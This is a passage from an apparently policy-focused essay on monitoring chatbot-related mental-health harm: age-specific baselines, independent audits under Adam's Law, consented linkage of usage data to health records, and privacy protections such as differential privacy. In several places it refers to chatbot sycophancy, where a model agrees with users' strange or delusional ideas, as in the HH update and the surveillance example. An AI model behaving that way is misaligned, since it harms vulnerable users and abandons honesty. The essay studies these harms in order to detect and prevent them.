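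Adolescents and adults need separate baselines, because a single rate for all users can hide a problem among adolescents. Suppose 5% of users are under 18, and each month a company flags 40 of every 100,000 adolescents and 20 of every 100,000 adults. The overall rate is 21 per 100,000. If the adolescent rate doubles to 80 and the adult rate stays the same, the overall rate rises only to 23, which might not reach any threshold.

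Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. They would measure how often adolescents return to a chatbot and how long they take to stop, because adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and less able to regulate their behavior. They would also monitor people over 65, who may be isolated and, as cognition declines, less able to judge what an AI is. They rank risks by age using developmental research and reported incidents, not measured rates of harm. A company would need to measure a baseline for each group before it could use the scheme to detect a change.

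California's new law may make it easier to calculate rates by age group. From 2027, operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong explain that an app will usually receive a signal placing the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Operators could use the same groups to calculate rates, as long as they choose the groups before looking at the results.

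### Independent auditors and health records

Williams and Scurrell point to aviation, medicine and financial accounting, where the law does not let companies be the sole judges of their own work. They also argue that companies are most likely to put off investigating slow harms, because these take months to appear and are hard to attribute to a product. In medicine, outside monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such monitoring.

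Adam's Law requires an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The operator pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how it tested the operator's safeguards. A company that follows suitable policies could therefore pass while harm among its users was rising. The operator must also commission an audit before releasing a major update that raises the risk to children. But the operator itself assesses whether the risk has risen, and since HH's tests looked good, it might not have triggered an audit.

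An auditor looking for early signs of harm would therefore need more than test results. In April 2025 the most important warning was in an internal discussion among the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone. An auditor should be able to read the objections employees raised before each launch and the company's answers to them. The auditor should also receive a random sample of past conversations, with names removed, and run the company's classifier on it to check the published rates.

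California now has general standards for independent AI audits, which the governor's office described as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Researchers outside the auditing firm would also benefit from seeing what auditors find. An early draft of Adam's Law would have let the Attorney General share confidential audit reports with qualified child safety researchers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

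Auditors can verify what happened inside a company, but they can't see which users became ill. Researchers could find this out by linking usage data to health records, with users' consent. For each volunteer, the company would send an independent body a coded identifier and a summary of use, such as hours per week and the model version. A health service would send diagnoses under the same code. Researchers would see the matched records but no names or messages.

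If a million people agreed, about 266 would develop a psychotic disorder in a year at the background rate, including about 27 of the 100,000 heaviest users. If heavy use doubled the risk, researchers would expect 53 cases in that group and could easily detect the difference within a year. They would still need to rule out the possibility that early illness had increased people's use, and the dates in the two sets of records would help.

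Researchers should recruit people while they are well, because a man who believes that his chatbot is helping him escape surveillance is unlikely to sign a form that shares his data with a hospital. They should ask participants how long the permission should last if they become ill, and remind them regularly that they can withdraw. They should also report how many people left and what is known about them.

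### The privacy objection

Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else because they believe nobody else is listening. If they learn that a company searches their conversations for signs of mental illness, they may stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few may lose the only place where they talk about suicide. Monitoring could then increase the harm it was meant to detect, while the company's figures would improve because its most troubled users had stopped disclosing their problems.

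Flagging individual users could also harm them directly. If a classifier has a specificity of 99%, most of the users it flags for psychosis do not have it, and each of them would have a false and damaging label in a company's files. Someone with a delusion of being watched who discovered the system would be hard to reassure, because the company really would be watching them.

Sensitive data may also outlast the purpose a company collected it for. Thieves can steal it, courts can demand it, and a new owner can buy it. A bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories, according to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa. A list of lonely and suggestible people would be valuable to researchers, but also to advertisers and fraudsters. Similarly, Purdue's sales staff used prescription data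 to choose which doctors to visit long before the company told them to look for misuse.

Safety laws can make this problem worse. Under Adam's Law, an operator that alerts a parent that a child may be about to attempt suicide must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete the child's account during that time. The records could help a family find out what happened, but the company will also still have a 16-year-old's conversations about suicide when that person is 19.

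Searching conversations for signs of harm intrudes on users' privacy more than searching them for fraud, because a diagnosis is more intimate than a fraud flag. Users who accept a search for fraud haven't necessarily accepted one for distress. Companies already store and scan these conversations, which partly supports the common argument that looking for harm adds little intrusion. OpenAI, for example, was scanning for fraud and foreign influence operations before it looked for distress.

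Much early warning doesn't require monitoring individuals. OpenAI could have caught HH with a sycophancy test and more attention to its own testers, without reading users' messages. Clinics can ask patients about chatbots, and researchers can survey volunteers. When a company does need real conversations, it can count warning signs in a random sample that it has separated from users' names, then delete the text. This would let it see whether harm was rising without identifying the people in trouble.

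A company can also protect people's privacy by adding a small random number to each count it publishes. Suppose it counts each person at most once and reports about 1,140 flagged users a week. If it uses a standard method called differential privacy and adds a random number with a standard deviation of about 14, the published figure can change anyone's odds of correctly guessing whether a particular person was counted by at most about 11%. The count already varies by about 34 from week to week by chance, so the added number hardly affects its value as a warning. The protection weakens as the company publishes more figures about the same people, and it doesn't stop the company's own staff from looking at the underlying data.

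Legal limits on how the data is used would reduce the remaining risk. Adam's Law bars operators from selling personal information they gather from children through a chatbot, and allows them to use or share it only for a few purposes, such as providing the service and keeping users safe. Legislators could give adults the same protection and bar insurers and employers from asking for the data. These limits would work only if enforced, and they couldn't undo a breach.

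These replies answer the objection to counting harm across a whole population much better than the objection to scoring individuals. A running risk score could help the driver's family reach him before he lost three weeks of sleep, but it would also cover the novelist and the translator, who are well and never asked to be monitored. A company could let adults opt in to such a score while they are well and opt out later. Someone who has had a psychotic episode before might want the chatbot to contact a brother if it starts to agree with strange ideas at four in the morning, while someone else might prefer to accept the risk and keep their conversations private.
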